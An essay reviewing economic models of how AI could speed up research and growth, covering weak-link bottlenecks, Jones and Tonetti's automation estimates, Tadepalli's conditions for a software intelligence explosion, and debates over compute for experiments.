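Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much faster a laboratory could make progress with better machines and the same budget. Like Jones and Tonetti, he treats the work as many complementary tasks, some done by machines and some by people. The laboratory in his model can also move money to wherever it is most productive.

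The effect of a small improvement in machines depends on their share of the research budget. In US and OECD statistics, labour accounts for about two thirds of R&D spending, which leaves a third for everything else. Making machines 1 per cent better would then speed up progress by about a third of 1 per cent. The machines' share falls as they improve, so the initial share understates how much the other inputs hold research back when the improvement is larger.

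With σ = 0.5, machines that were a hundred times as productive would make progress 2.04 times faster, and infinitely productive machines would make it 2.25 times faster. The 2.25 is higher than the 1.5 in the three-input example because the laboratory no longer needs to spend a third of its budget on machines. It can use that money to buy 50% more of every other input, which multiplies the original 1.5 by another 1.5.

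But AI is only part of laboratories' non-labour spending, which also covers buildings, materials, microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI accounts for half of the non-labour tasks and only AI becomes infinitely good, the speed-up falls to 1.44.

AI can also take over tasks that people do now. At σ = 0.5, every ceiling is then 1/s², where s is the share of the original budget that went to tasks AI has not transformed.

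| Tasks with infinite productivity | Share of original budget on the rest | Most that progress can speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of non-labour tasks | 83% | 1.44 times |
| All non-labour tasks | 67% | 2.25 times |
| All non-labour tasks and 25% of human tasks | 50% | 4 times |
| Half of non-labour tasks and 90% of human tasks | 23% | 18 times |
| All non-labour tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7% | 225 times |

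Benjamin Jones gives all of these figures except the 18, which follows from the same formula. The last two rows differ because of the laboratory's other equipment. A 225-fold speed-up would require infinitely productive microscopes and buildings as well as AI that does nine tenths of the human work.

He defines "transformative" AI as AI that makes progress ten times faster. With σ = 0.5, this is impossible until machines take over about half of the tasks people do, however good the machines are. If they took over 60 per cent, they would have to become about a hundred times as productive as today's machines to reach that speed, and at 80 per cent about ten times. Once machines do more than half of the tasks, automating more of them is therefore a good substitute for making the machines more intelligent.

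Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with millions of AI researchers. Jones calculates that such a country would not produce a tenfold speed-up if more than half of human research tasks could not be done on a computer.

Smaller speed-ups would still matter a great deal. If productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, a 1.44-fold speed-up, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's level instead of about 15 times.

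These ceilings depend on the assumption that the laboratory can buy more of the scarce inputs at today's prices. Jones defends this assumption by pointing out that R&D is only about 3 per cent of the economy. It is less plausible when a whole industry is competing for the same specialists or equipment. Some inputs, such as the years a clinical trial takes, are hard to buy at any price.

The shares also differ between fields. Mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so very capable AI could speed them up enormously, whereas drug development and particle physics depend on experiments. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, similarly argues that AI can go through the stages of software development thousands of times without touching the physical world, but drugs and chips need physical tests. AI research looks more like software, although its tests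 use a lot of computing power.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

All these results depend on σ, and the evidence that it is below 1 is better than the evidence for any particular value. Benjamin Jones's figure of 0.5 comes from a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how a team's success depends on its members' abilities in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found complementarity in every field, with a median σ of about 0.5. But this measures how well one researcher can replace another, and a machine might replace a researcher more or less easily.

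He also argues from experience that faster computers have not sped up economics nearly as much as they have sped up calculation. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute. This supports the general point about bottlenecks, but it can't show that σ is below 1. Even if σ were exactly 1, making matrix inversion a hundred million times faster would speed up research by only 20 per cent if it made up 1 per cent of the cost of research.

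Cost shares are a better test, because they would stay constant if σ were 1, however cheap computing became. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power grew enormously. They take this as evidence that σ is below 1.

The fall is surprisingly small, though. At the pace of Moore's Law, chips become about a thousand times denser in twenty years. If computers had kept doing the same tasks and σ were 0.5, their share of income should have fallen several hundredfold, not by less than a third. So either σ is close to 1 or computers kept taking on new tasks. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for the second possibility, which is more plausible because computers have spread into almost every kind of work. In that case, a model with a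 fixed list of tasks would be a poor guide to changes over decades.

Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, which mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these values as upper limits because the estimates also include the effect of firms switching whole tasks from people to machines. None of the studies measured research, so applying their results to AI laboratories is an extrapolation.

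### Slow suppliers and the productivity slowdown

Bottlenecks could also slow the economy after research has succeeded. In what Benjamin Jones calls a double bottleneck, a laboratory's slowest tasks hold back each technology, and the slowest technologies then hold back the economy. If this is right, some of the slowdown in economic growth could come from an imbalance between industries, even if ideas had not become harder to find.

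*Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2023) develops this explanation for the United States. For example, better engine software and sensors could not by themselves make electric cars practical while batteries stored too little energy. Batteries became more of a bottleneck because everything around them had improved. Lithium-ion batteries then made it possible to mass-produce fully electric cars, and also led to uses that few people had expected, such as drones.

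In their model, an industry innovates faster when its suppliers' technologies improve. Because these improvements are complements, uneven improvement across suppliers leads to less innovation than even improvement with the same average. In the three-input formula, inputs of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 average 1 but produce only 0.82. An improvement by any supplier helps its customers, but the same improvement would help more if it went to the slowest supplier.

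Acemoglu and colleagues tested this on 462 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007. For every five-year period, they calculated the average productivity growth of each industry's suppliers and its variance, a measure of how unevenly that growth was spread among them. They found that an industry's own productivity grew faster when its suppliers' average growth was higher, and more slowly when that growth was more uneven. The results were similar when they added 42 industries outside manufacturing for the years from 1987.

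The variance of productivity growth across manufacturing industries has also roughly tripled since the mid-1970s, largely because productivity grew faster in computers and electronics than in other industries. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that had the variance stayed at its 1977–1987 level, manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast in 1997–2007 as it did, close to its pace in the previous two decades. They identify pharmaceuticals and printed circuit assembly among the bottlenecks, and medical instruments and industrial valves among the industries held back by bottlenecks.

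Bloom and colleagues instead argue that ideas are getting harder to find, which implies that growth will keep slowing unless research effort keeps rising. If imbalance is the cause, growth should take off once the lagging industries catch up, a prediction that Acemoglu and colleagues themselves call "perhaps even rash".

Imbalance could explain part of the high β for the US economy, a value that other studies also question. It is a less convincing explanation for chips, because semiconductors were among the fastest-improving industries and their research productivity still fell steeply.

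The theory is hard to test partly because something else could have affected suppliers and their customers at the same time. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the variation in US suppliers' productivity that they could predict from the same industries in France, Germany and Britain. The result was almost the same, although this method can't rule out shocks that hit an industry in every country at once, such as the spread of computers.

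They also found that technical fields produce fewer new patents when the fields they build on advance unevenly. But when they excluded the broad patent class that includes computers, this effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, raise a more serious problem, which is that the manufacturing data behind the main result look very different from other productivity data. When they repeated the analysis with better data on fewer, broader industries, uneven progress among suppliers was "if anything, good for growth". Broad industries may hide the imbalances that matter, since one category can contain both a fast supplier and a slow one. However, Acemoglu and colleagues found the harmful effect in nine countries with only 30 broad industries each, so broad categories alone don't explain the disagreement. Fernald and Piga consider the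 theory an intriguing conjecture. Because the sign of the effect depends on the data set, the theory is not yet a reason to discard the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

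## Automating one task after another

The ceilings on weak-link production come from a fixed list of tasks that machines can do, but that list grows over time. Combine harvesters took over threshing, lifts began to run without operators, and software now does most of what travel agents did. Each step removes a task that could hold output back and frees people to work on the tasks that remain.

### Why steady automation gives steady growth

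*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models AI as one more stage in the automation of one task after another. In the model, this automation can continue for a very long time without growth speeding up.

The reason is easiest to see with σ = 0.5, when tasks are like consecutive steps. If machines do their steps almost instantly and then take over half of the people's steps, the total time halves. The people who used to do those steps can then help with the others, which halves it again, and the same workforce produces four times as much. More generally, if h is the share of tasks that still need people, the most that a fixed workforce can produce is proportional to

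h^(−1/(1−σ))

If machines take over 2 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year, this limit rises by about 4 per cent a year at σ = 0.5, and by just under 3 per cent at σ = 0.3. Growth stays steady even though machines take over fewer tasks each year. This fits the history of the United States, where income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years while electricity, engines and computers took over one kind of work after another. To speed up growth, AI would have to take over a larger fraction of the remaining tasks each year than earlier machines did.

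If machines make all goods, including more machines, output depends on the stock of machines and no longer on the number of workers. Suppose a fifth of output goes into new machines and 5 per cent of the old ones wear out each year. At today's ratio of output to capital, the economy would then grow by 3 per cent a year. If machines were twice as productive, it would grow by 11 per cent. If machines also did the research that makes machines better, the growth rate would keep rising. Aghion and colleagues found that growth could explode in this way if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

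### Three ways automation could end

Jones and Tonetti start from the same model and consider three possible futures, which differ in what happens to the last human tasks.

In one scenario, some tasks always need a person. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks likely to stay human for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. If 5 per cent of tasks stay human and machines become infinitely good at the other 95 per cent, output rises about 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. After that, the economy grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining 5 per cent. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at half a per cent a year, so a country could automate 95 per cent of its tasks and end up growing more slowly than it does today.

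In another, machines take over every task by some date, and growth explodes.

The remaining possibility is that the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. There is then no ceiling on output, but growth may or may not explode. That depends on how strongly growth feeds back into research and automation, which Jones and Tonetti measure with a number they call Φ (phi). In their model, 1 per cent more total output pays for research and machines that eventually raise output per person by Φ per cent. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth per person settles at

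Φ · n / (1 − Φ)

where n is the growth rate of the population. With n at 1 per cent, a Φ of 0.5 gives long-run growth of 1 per cent a year, 0.9 gives 9 per cent and 0.98 gives 49 per cent. When Φ is close to 1, even a small error in estimating it changes the result enormously.

### How much past growth came from automation

To calibrate the model, Jones and Tonetti estimated how much automation had contributed to past growth. In their account, a firm automates a task when a machine costs the same as the workers who do it. The firm saves nothing at that moment, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines keep improving faster than people do.

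Productivity growth then has two parts. There is a baseline, made up of people getting better at their tasks and other improvements such as better products. On top of it comes the machines' lead, meaning how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs, multiplied by capital's share of income. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the calculation runs as follows:

- Labour-augmenting productivity (output per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income) grew by 2.3 per cent a year.
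- Machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ = 0.3, that alone adds 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 points.
- The baseline is therefore about −0.1 per cent a year.
- Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year, and capital received 35 per cent of income. To make up the difference, machines must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people.

In all six sectors that Jones and Tonetti studied, machines' productivity grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. These figures are lower bounds if, as Jones and Tonetti assume, firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs. To support this assumption, they cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

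They then asked what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines improved just as quickly. Improving machines that do a fixed set of tasks becomes less and less valuable, so capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023 instead of rising to 42 per cent, and 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity would not have happened. Stopping in 1987 would have eliminated 57 per cent of productivity growth in the car industry and about half in retail and software.

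If this is right, the main benefit of progress in machines has come from using them for more and more tasks. But the result depends on how fast machines took over tasks, and no statistical agency records that. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade, a measurement they themselves call "heroic".

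They also tested other assumptions. For private business, the results were:

| Assumption | Machines' lead over people, points a year | Productivity growth lost without new automation since 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.1 | not given |

A loss of 134 per cent means that productivity would have fallen. The last row is the most worrying because if ChatGPT's automation rates were twice the true ones, the machines' measured lead would almost disappear, and the method could no longer show that automation had mattered much. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary, but this would not reveal a bias that every run shared.

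The estimates have already changed a good deal. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti estimated the machines' lead at no less than 5 points a year. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave that February, put automation's share of past growth at around half. The 3-point lead and the 87 per cent loss come from their March 2026 draft, which they still label preliminary.

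### Simulating the coming decades

For the future, Jones and Tonetti assume that research takes a fixed share of output and uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They also assume that ideas very quickly become harder to find, with β = 3 and λ = 1.

They ran this model with two rates of improvement in machines. The slower continues the record of private business, and the faster makes the whole economy resemble the computer industry:

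| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, points a year | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Feedback, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Income | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | infinite around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

With the slower rate, the three long-run futures look the same for about 75 years. It makes no visible difference this century whether people will always have to do 3 per cent of the tasks or none. With the faster rate, the futures visibly differ within four decades.

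The faster scenario starts in 2020 with growth already twice the US average, so its dates are not a forecast of what AI will do. The slower one is just as uncertain, because its Φ depends on the automation rates from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula linking Φ to those rates. If the true rates were half as high, the formula would give a Φ of about 0.57 and long-run growth of about 1.3 per cent a year, and automation would not speed up growth.

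In slides for a talk in May 2026, Charles Jones showed growth reaching 13 per cent by 2040 in the faster scenario, up from nearly 10 per cent in the March draft. He may also have lowered σ. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an example from the published version of his essay in which GDP rises by 19 per cent when AI replaces half of all inputs. The formula for infinitely productive machines gives that result with σ = 0.2, but gives 35 per cent with σ = 0.3. If the new simulations use the lower σ, something else in them must have changed to make growth faster.

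### Why the explosion waits for the last weak links

Even in the faster scenario, with Φ far above 1, it takes forty years for growth to explode. The formula for what a fixed workforce can produce shows why. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, machines did 81 per cent of the tasks in private business in 2023. At σ = 0.3, the limit on output then rises as follows:

| Share of tasks machines do | Limit on output, relative to 2023 |
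|---|---|
| 81% | 1 |
| 90% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 67 |
| 99.9% | 1,800 |

Raising the share of tasks automated from 81 to 90 per cent multiplies the limit by two and a half. Going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies it by 27, and so does going from 99 to 99.9 per cent. An economy could therefore have automated nearly all of its tasks and still have almost all of the gain ahead of it.

The last tasks also take a long time to automate. If 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks are automated each year, the human share takes 135 years to fall to a tenth of its current level. At 4.2 per cent a year, the average rate in the computer industry, it takes 55 years. Growth shortens these times by providing more output to spend on research, but this effect is weak at first because human labour still limits output.

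### Is past automation a guide?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that little in this model is specific to AI. Its building blocks would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. Responding to the January draft, Coey suggests several changes that might make growth faster.

The model assumes that every new idea improves all machines at once, whereas firms have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. They had the same reasons between 1950 and 2023, so the historical automation rates already include the effect of such research. For growth to break with the past, AI would have to make targeted research more effective than it used to be.

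Coey thinks it might, by helping scientists find and combine earlier work and choose more promising lines of research. In the idea production function, λ would rise or β would fall. If β fell from 3 to 2, Jones and Tonetti's formula would put Φ at about 1.4 even in the slower scenario, and growth would eventually explode. Their rough estimate of how long that takes is 1/((Φ − 1) · g), where g is the initial growth rate, or about 120 years if growth starts at 2 per cent. Better research could therefore change the economy's long-run path but have little effect for decades.

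Another of Coey's suggestions is to add digital workers, which companies could accumulate as they now accumulate machines. In the existing model, a digital worker would count as a machine unless it could do tasks that no other machine can, so the question is how soon AI can do the remaining tasks. Coey also points out that people often use AI as a helper. If AI made people much better at the bottleneck tasks, growth could stay well above half a per cent a year even if some tasks always needed a person. Coey doesn't build a model with any of these features, and concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model".

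The blog Bayesian Investor disputes the timing. It predicts that the economy will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, because AI changed about a decade ago from systems built for one task to systems whose learning carries over to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect of this change. The blog also predicts that robots will do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and that the later weak links will mostly be things like energy.

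The historical data can't settle this. In Jones and Tonetti's series, the automation rate for private business has slowed slightly since 2000, while the rate in software has risen a great deal. The figures would look the same whether AI was about to spread beyond software or would stay there. The blog's main evidence is that AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks on a computer, and it extends this trend to physical work without measurements of robots. Charles Jones uses the self-driving car to show how long it can take to automate a weak link. More than twenty years have passed since self-driving cars raced in a 2005 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

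The author also argues that the elasticity of substitution will cease to matter once human labour is no longer the weak link, but that does not follow. If energy limits output, σ still determines how far other inputs can make up for it. The shift from labour to energy changes how quickly the weak link can improve. Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. An economy growing by 30 per cent a year doubles in less than three years, so it would have to double its energy supply about as often, or use energy far more efficiently.

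The historical record is therefore good evidence of how growth behaves while people still have to do some of the essential tasks, but it is much weaker evidence of when they will no longer have to. Jones and Tonetti disagree with the blog mainly about when that will happen.

### Working around a missing task

Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks. In their model, new methods can change how people or machines do a task, but firms can never drop it. For example, farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

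In reality, firms can sometimes drop a task altogether. A bank that moves online no longer needs anyone to hand cash across a counter. In a weak-link model, dropping a task has the same effect as doing it infinitely well, because in both cases the task no longer limits output. Firms could therefore remove some weak links without waiting for a machine that can do the work.

ChatGPT's task lists leave out this kind of change. For the car industry, Jones and Tonetti asked it for tasks that workers or machines performed in 1950 and still perform today. The lists therefore omit tasks that the industry has since eliminated, so the automation rates may understate how fast the industry removed weak links. They also omit tasks that became essential after 1950, which biases the rates the other way, and nobody has measured which omission is larger.

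Reorganising work can also make progress more uneven. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, where AI can run several neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain. Splitting work between people and AI allows each to specialise but creates coordination costs, so it can be worthwhile to give AI a step that a person would do better.

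Suppose AI can do nine of ten steps but a person has to do the fifth. The work then passes from AI to the person and back. If AI becomes just good enough at the fifth step, both handovers disappear and it can run the whole sequence. Demirer and colleagues find that productivity can respond non-linearly to better AI in this way, so a firm may gain little from AI for years and then gain a lot from one small improvement.

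Firms can work around some tasks that have not been automated, so weak links may disappear sooner than they would if every task had to be automated. Workarounds help least when nobody can drop or approximate the task, as with testing whether a drug is safe.

### More AI workers or more capable ones

Coey's complaint that the model has no loop in which AI improves itself applies most directly to AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds such a loop. Its model divides AI research into tasks, as Aghion and colleagues do for the economy, with computing power in place of machines. It holds the stock of chips and the number of human researchers fixed.

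AI can improve in two ways in this model. It can become more efficient, doing more work with the same chips on tasks it can already do, or more capable, doing tasks that previously only people could do. In Cunningham and Shetty's orchard, greater efficiency corresponds to having more robots, and greater capability to having taller ones.

In models that treat research labour as a single quantity, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

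The distinction changes the hundredfold case. Suppose AI can do half of the research tasks, measured by cost, and σ = 0.5. Research labour on that half rises a hundredfold, while people carry on with the other half as before. Research output is then

1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5/1) = 1.98

times its old level. With unlimited AI labour it would be 2. If λ = 1, progress also becomes 1.98 times as fast at first. For a technology that used to double once a year, growth is back to its old rate after 3.6 years if β is 0.2, and after 17 months if β is 0.5.

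If AI could do three quarters of the tasks instead of half, output would be 3.9 times its old level. Output would also reach just under 4 times its old level if AI did only half of the tasks but the researchers it replaced moved to the remaining ones.

Tadepalli assumes that a laboratory always moves people and computing power to wherever they are most useful. With σ = 0.5, the formula for research output gives the following multiples of what the human researchers would produce alone:

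| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to human labour | AI labour 100 times human labour | AI labour 10,000 times human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 75% | 2 | 15 | 16 |
| 90% | 2 | 55 | 99 |
| 99% | 2 | 101 | 5,050 |

Large gains require both more AI labour and AI that can do more of the tasks. If AI can do only half of the tasks, extra AI labour soon stops helping because the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If there is little AI labour, extra capability doesn't help either, because the same computing power has to cover more tasks.

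### When the loop sustains itself

To find out whether progress would keep accelerating, Tadepalli links both kinds of improvement to the level of AI technology, A. Each 1 per cent rise in A increases AI labour by η (eta) per cent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) per cent. By the same reasoning as for the whole economy, the limit that people set on research then rises by μ/(1−σ) per cent. In the long run, research output follows whichever grows more slowly, the amount of AI labour or this limit. Accelerating progress from software alone therefore requires both

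- efficiency returns, λη/β, above 1, and
- capability returns, λμ/((1−σ)β), above 1.

If η = 1, the efficiency returns are the same as r in the models where AI does all the research. Eth and Davidson start from full automation, but Tadepalli's condition doesn't require it. AI never does every task in this model, but progress can still accelerate without limit if the human share shrinks fast enough. If only one of the two conditions holds, progress may speed up for a while before it slows.

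Tadepalli estimates AI capability from the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This horizon has doubled every four to seven months. To convert it into a share of research tasks, Tadepalli assumes that the share of tasks longer than a given length falls by a constant proportion whenever that length doubles. Each doubling of the horizon then automates the same fraction of the tasks still left to humans.

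The efficiency estimate comes from studies of how quickly the computing power needed for a given result has fallen. The main results are:

| | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Both central estimates are above 1, but both ranges extend well below it. When Tadepalli randomly sampled each input to reflect its uncertainty, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of them.

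This result is surprising if one expects the last human tasks to be the main obstacle, but it depends partly on σ, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. With Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 and everything else unchanged, the central estimate of capability returns would fall to about 1.9, still above the efficiency estimate. A more serious doubt is whether the length of a research task is a good measure of how hard it is for AI. Choosing which experiment to run may take a researcher ten minutes and still be one of the last things AI learns to do well. If such tasks are common, the human share is shrinking more slowly than one would infer from the time horizon.

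Efficiency progress is also hard to measure, and published estimates of its rate differ by a factor of about ten. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent.

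Even past the threshold, the explosion could still be slow. With returns of 1.07, doubling cumulative research effort eventually raises the growth rate by only about 5 per cent. The feedback was similarly weak in a typical run of Forethought's simulation, which assumed that AI does all the research.

Tadepalli's model includes only the chips that run AI researchers. It leaves out those needed to train new systems and test ideas, so the 49 per cent chance of an explosion applies only if there are enough chips for both.

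## Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas because nobody can yet tell from theory alone whether a change to a training method will improve a model. Researchers have to train one model with the change and another without it, then compare the two. They usually start with small models because these need less computing power, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Laboratories therefore test promising changes again on larger models before the final training run, which produces the model they release.

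### How much computing power goes to experiments

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running its models. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models it released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found much the same at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange:

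| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024–Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder is an upper limit on experiments, because it also covers models that the companies never released and synthetic data (AI-generated training material). OpenAI's accounts separate "research" compute from "training" compute, but nobody outside the company knows how it distinguishes the two. Epoch AI puts the research part at $2 billion. If that part is mostly experiments, OpenAI spent between $2 billion and $4.5 billion on experiments, out of total compute spending of $6.8 billion.

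Experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending, which is what these figures measure, because failed jobs and waiting between runs leave chips idle more often during experiments than during a final run. The OpenAI figures come from documents shown to investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter of 2024.

Companies behind the leaders can avoid some of this cost by copying what already works, so Denain and Wu expected them to spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to test it. A laboratory undergoing a software intelligence explosion would have no leader to copy, so it couldn't avoid the cost this way.

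High spending on experiments shows that laboratories find them valuable with today's researchers, but not how well a laboratory could do with the same chips and far more thinking.

### The hundredfold case with a fixed number of chips

Suppose research labour and experimental compute have equal weight in the CES function and both start at 1. The table shows research output when labour rises and experimental compute stays fixed. If λ = 1, software progress immediately speeds up by the same factors.

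| ρ | σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Labour × 1 million | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 7.7 | 36 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 15 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

In the hundredfold case, research becomes 10 times as fast if σ = 1, about 6 times as fast if ρ = −0.2, and 1.98 times as fast if ρ = −1. With β = 0.5 and labour constant after the jump, a technology that used to double once a year doubles 4.3 times in the first year if σ = 1, 3.2 times if ρ = −0.2, and 1.5 times if ρ = −1.

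With equal weights the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ), so when ρ is close to zero, a small change in it changes the ceiling greatly. Moving ρ from −0.2 to −0.1 raises the exponent from 5 to 10 and the ceiling from 32 to 1,024. Yet doubling labour would raise output by 40 per cent at −0.2 and 41 per cent at −0.1, a difference too small for any laboratory to detect in its own records.

The weights matter as much as ρ. If compute has a weight of two thirds instead of one half, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 drops from 32 to 7.6, and a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only 3 times as fast. If compute has a weight of one third, the ceiling rises to 243.

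### The case that compute would stop an explosion

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes the best-known argument that compute would be a bottleneck. If experiments and ideas are complements, software alone can speed up progress only until the laboratory runs short of compute for experiments. The laboratory then needs more chips, and obtaining them requires physical work.

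No good estimate of σ for AI research existed, so Epoch AI used one from US manufacturing, where a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. According to Epoch AI, a value this low would end a software intelligence explosion before software becomes ten times as efficient.

Epoch AI doesn't show the calculation, but the CES function gives a similar answer. Suppose labour and compute start with equal cost shares, and research labour then grows in proportion to software efficiency. Growth accelerates only while labour's cost share is above 1/r. With σ = 0.7 and r = 3, acceleration stops once software is five times as efficient, because labour's share has fallen to a third. If λ = 1, progress is by then only 14 per cent faster than at the start. Acceleration would continue past a tenfold improvement in efficiency only if r were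 above 3.7, and it would never begin if r were below 2.

The value σ = 0.7 is harder to defend, because a washing machine factory is a poor model of an AI laboratory. Epoch AI offers two other pieces of evidence. First, among the kinds of software it has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress in algorithms, each about three- to fourfold a year. Second, programming libraries and AI coding tools have already automated much of the work of research without dramatically speeding it up.

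The first fact suggests that compute contributes to progress, but as Epoch AI acknowledges, it can't show how hard compute is to replace. Money and talent flowing into AI could also have driven both trends. The second fact fits complementary inputs, but it would also fit σ = 1 if coding was a small part of research costs. Epoch AI considers all this evidence weak and doesn't rule out that σ is 1 or more in AI research. It treats a software intelligence explosion as unlikely by default.

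### Can better thinking replace experiments?

The most detailed reply is Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It starts from economic estimates of ρ, about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap software progress at between 2 and 100 times today's speed. It then gives reasons why AI research may be less constrained than these estimates imply.

One strong objection to using the manufacturing figure is that it comes from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. When labour only doubles, values of ρ from −1 to 0 all give similar output. An explosion would change the ratio by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the CES function over such a range. But this doesn't imply that the bottleneck is weaker than the figure suggests, since the true ceiling could just as well be lower.

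Forethought also points out that estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because a sudden influx of workers is not much use with the existing equipment, but firms eventually invent methods that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. Fast-thinking AI researchers might do in days or weeks the reorganising that takes firms years. But if discovering the new methods requires experiments, thinking faster can speed up the process only to a limited extent.

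Forethought gives a toy example of complete substitution in which AI researchers do an experiment's calculations in their heads. But the researchers themselves run on chips, and reasoning through the calculations would use far more computing power than performing them directly. The example shows that σ can't be below 1 in the most extreme case, but it isn't a practical way around a shortage of chips.

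A more practical possibility is that better researchers would learn more from each experiment. They could choose more promising ideas, test several at once, and stop a run as soon as it was clearly failing. Economic estimates measure the effect of adding workers, so they are little help in predicting the effect of smarter or faster ones. In a survey cited by Forethought, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times.

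That would exceed the ceiling of 5.7 for ρ = −0.4, even though the best employees are far from infinitely good. If the answer is roughly right, either ρ is closer to zero or compute has a smaller weight. However, the answer is a guess about a situation none of the eight has seen. Choosing experiments more carefully can also only recover compute that would otherwise be wasted. If researchers currently learn nothing from nine tenths of experimental compute, choosing perfectly would make the total go ten times as far. Any further gain would have to come from running the useful experiments with less compute.

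Forethought argues that the number of experiments would grow along with research labour, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. The CES calculation with one fixed input would then no longer apply. This reply weakens Epoch AI's argument more than any of the others.

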